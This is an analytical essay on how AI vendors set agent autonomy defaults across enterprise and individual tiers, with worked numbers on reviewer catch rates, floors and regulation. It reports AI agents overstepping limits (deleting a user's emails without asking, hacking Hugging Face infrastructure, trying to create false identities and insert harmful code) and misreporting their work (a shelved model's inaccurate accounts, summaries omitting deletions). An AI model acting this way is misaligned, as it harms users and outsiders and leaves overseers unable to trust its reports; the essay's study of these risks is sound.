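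Tiers can separate models for a while. On 3 September, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first so that they could deal with security vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). By 29 September the model was also powering dots, according to OpenAI's safety documentation (2026). Enterprises, supposedly the cautious customers, therefore got the new model first.

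Suppose a model goes beyond its instructions in 100 of every million actions. An automatic reviewer that catches 89% of these lets 11 through. A person who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, lets about 86 through. If the company's next model oversteps twice as often, 22 and 173 get through. The harm doubles on both plans, but it increases by more on the plan with human approvals unless its reviewers catch more than the testers did.

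A company could train a more cautious model for its enterprise tier, or give enterprise customers the same model with stricter instructions. Training a separate model costs more, but an agent may not follow the stricter instructions. Summer Yue told her agent to ask before acting, and it deleted her emails without asking.

OpenAI faced the shared-model problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved after planning to release it in both ChatGPT and Codex in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and fail to describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work.

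Requiring approval before each action might stop some of the overstepping, but it helps less with agents' inaccurate reports. These are a particular problem for companies that have moved human review to the end of the job. An engineer who checks an overnight run in the morning may start with the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out a deleted folder, the engineer may never look for it. An independent log would still record the deletion, but someone would have to read it.

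### Other people's agents

A bank can choose the settings for its own agents but not for those of everyone who deals with it. A supplier's agent might send it an invoice, or a volunteer's agent might change free software that the bank's systems depend on. The bank can write conditions into the supplier's contract, but it probably has no contract with the volunteer.

Tests at AI companies have already harmed outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, during testing, OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in cybersecurity tests. In some, a model tried to set up false online identities or slip harmful code into a public software project. Anthropic's Mythos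 5 took most of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

These cases show that an organisation can be careful about its own agents and still be harmed by another organisation's. They can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary customer's agent harms somebody else, because no hobbyist ran these agents and testing whether an agent can hack is unusually dangerous work.

Employees at a cautious firm can also use less restricted agents through their personal accounts. Even a well-designed enterprise tier doesn't help much if staff do the risky part of their work on another tier.

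### Trying a default on individuals first

It makes sense for a company to introduce a new default first where mistakes do less harm. A hobbyist losing a weekend project is less serious than a patient losing medical records, and the company can find faults before they reach a hospital.

Success with individuals then becomes an argument, though only a partly sound one, for changing the enterprise default. Months of smooth use by hobbyists could help establish how often automatic review fails, but not how much a firm would lose when it does, which is much more than a hobbyist would.

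The failure rate may not carry over either. Auto mode has to judge whether an action matches what the user asked for, and Anthropic warned at the launch in March that the mode may allow risky actions when it lacks context about the user's systems. It needs far more of that context on a large company's network than on a hobbyist's laptop.

Anthropic announced its plan for Enterprise before it had any results from the new individual default, so the individual rollout looks more like the first stage of a planned release than a test of whether to extend it. The delay since then might be because Anthropic wanted more evidence, but it could equally be because customers objected or because of technical work with its cloud partners.

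An administrator deciding whether to accept the new default should ask for results from organisations with similar systems. Garner Health's experience with 550 employees would be more useful to another health company than results from a much larger number of hobby projects, as long as both companies were using the agent to write software.

### Administrator limits hold if somebody sets them

The best argument for tiers is that an organisation can replace the default with its own. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Team plans switched to auto mode in August, an administrator who had set a default in the spring kept it without having to do anything.

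This protection works whatever the AI company's reasons for changing the default, but somebody has to set the limit. Administrators are paid to consider such settings, so they may be less likely to just accept a default than new employees filling in a pension form, but a ten-person firm may not have a dedicated administrator. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many organisations set their own limits. If most large ones do, their vendors' defaults matter much less than they seem to when only starting modes are compared.

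### Some enterprise protections reach everyone

Individuals can also get features that companies want. Anthropic's auto mode has rules about which confidential information an agent may use and where it may send it. The reviewer checks whether code is going to a public or private destination, because a routine private upload could be a leak if it were public. It also checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

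These rules clearly suit a company with secrets and many programmers, but they also benefit freelancers. Anthropic says it used its testing to strengthen auto mode across all its products.

Anthropic would gain very little by giving individuals a weaker reviewer, even though Mussa and Rosen would expect the seller to make the cheap version worse. A bank is unlikely to buy the Enterprise plan just to get a better reviewer, and a freelancer's accident, if widely reported, would damage the whole product's reputation. Banks do pay for central control and detailed records, so Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to keep those for organisations.

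We should therefore expect protections built into the agent to spread more easily than tools for managing it. This would help hobbyists more than small regulated firms, which also need the records.

### Minimum standards for every plan

A company can also set a floor, a minimum standard that applies to all its tiers. In the worked example, suppose the company keeps its two tiers but doesn't offer full autonomy to anyone. Individuals then get the middle setting and enterprises get full approvals.

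| Arrangement | Average value to customers | After costs to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Middle setting for all | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Two tiers without a floor | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Two tiers with a floor | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Tiers with a floor are the best of the three for society. But the company gives up a third of the value it could offer its customers, so it may not want the floor unless accidents would damage its reputation or the law makes it pay for them.

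A regulator could set a minimum standard for every agent plan. In *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987) studied minimum quality standards and price ceilings, among other ways to correct a monopolist's product range, and showed that a price ceiling leads the monopolist to improve its lowest-quality versions. For agents, a minimum standard seems more practical than a price ceiling. It could require every plan to include a basic activity record, for example, though an expensive requirement might lead a company to drop its cheapest plan.

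#### OpenAI's decision not to release a model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company-wide floor in 2026. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the safety concerns came from the company's own researchers.

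OpenAI cancelled the planned release in both ChatGPT and Codex, at some commercial cost. It could have kept the release from enterprises and offered it to individuals who were willing to take the risk, and many hobbyists would probably have accepted. The cancellation is better evidence of a minimum level of caution across all tiers than a published principle would be.

The company had also strengthened the earlier GPT-6 Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes this to the model's ability to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Protections of this kind apply to the model itself, so a customer can't remove them by choosing a looser approval setting.

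Seetharaman reported on 1 September that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences. The pause affected future products for every kind of customer, though no customer had caused the break-in.

#### Written rules for models

OpenAI sets a more general minimum standard in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, published in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight.

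Customers can still grant agents different amounts of autonomy. If a hobbyist tells an agent to reorganise an entire disk without asking, the agent is following that person's intent when it does so. Going on to reorganise a shared drive would go beyond that intent, whatever plan the hobbyist is on.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, more bluntly ranks human control above autonomy and above finishing the task. It would have a model fail a task rather than work around a rule. For example, an agent without permission to delete some old contracts would have to leave them alone, even if the drive stayed untidy. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so for now it shows the company's intentions rather than its models' behavior.

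Floors like these are limited because customers who dislike one company's floor can go elsewhere, which Hirschman called "exit". OpenClaw's popularity suggests that some would. The boldest users might then end up with an agent that has fewer protections than the one they left. One company's floor can therefore reduce the harm its own customers cause, but it can't protect outsiders from everyone's agents.

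### Where the tiers seem to be heading

Tiers could develop in three ways, and each would leave a different record.

Product tiers would keep caution and autonomy side by side if enterprises kept their approvals, individuals had more autonomy, and AI companies treated the difference as permanent. Something close to this exists for regulated customers, since Anthropic leaves Cowork off for organisations with HIPAA settings. Evidence of a lasting difference is much weaker for other enterprises. Anthropic has described their different default in Claude Code as temporary, and OpenAI turned dots on for them within weeks of launch.

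Delayed convergence on autonomy would give enterprises the same loose settings as individuals a few months later, and their extra controls would gradually stop mattering. The best example is dots, whose Enterprise default went from off to on in seven weeks. But turning an agent on doesn't remove its checks, since administrators can still refuse dots, and ChatGPT must still ask before important actions under OpenAI's general rule for connected apps.

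The last possibility is that both groups converge on automatic review, with stricter limits for enterprises. Software would check most of an agent's actions, and organisations would keep human approval for a few. This possibility best fits Anthropic's stated plan for Claude Code, some companies' early adoption of auto mode, and Cowork's rule that staff on Team and Enterprise plans must approve changes to connected systems one task at a time.

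This third pattern is the most likely for ordinary enterprises, though the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question. If Anthropic waits another year to change the Enterprise default, the delay will be hard to tell apart from a lasting difference between tiers. Codex shows little movement in any direction because OpenAI starts individuals and enterprises with similar settings.

If Anthropic makes the change and nearly every Enterprise customer keeps auto mode, that won't prove they wanted it. In Madrian and Shea's study, most employees kept a default savings rate that few would have chosen. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning administrators to two groups, giving one the new default and asking the other to choose between auto mode and approvals with neither preselected. If 80% of the first group kept auto mode but only 40% of the second chose it, half of the apparent agreement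 would come from the default.
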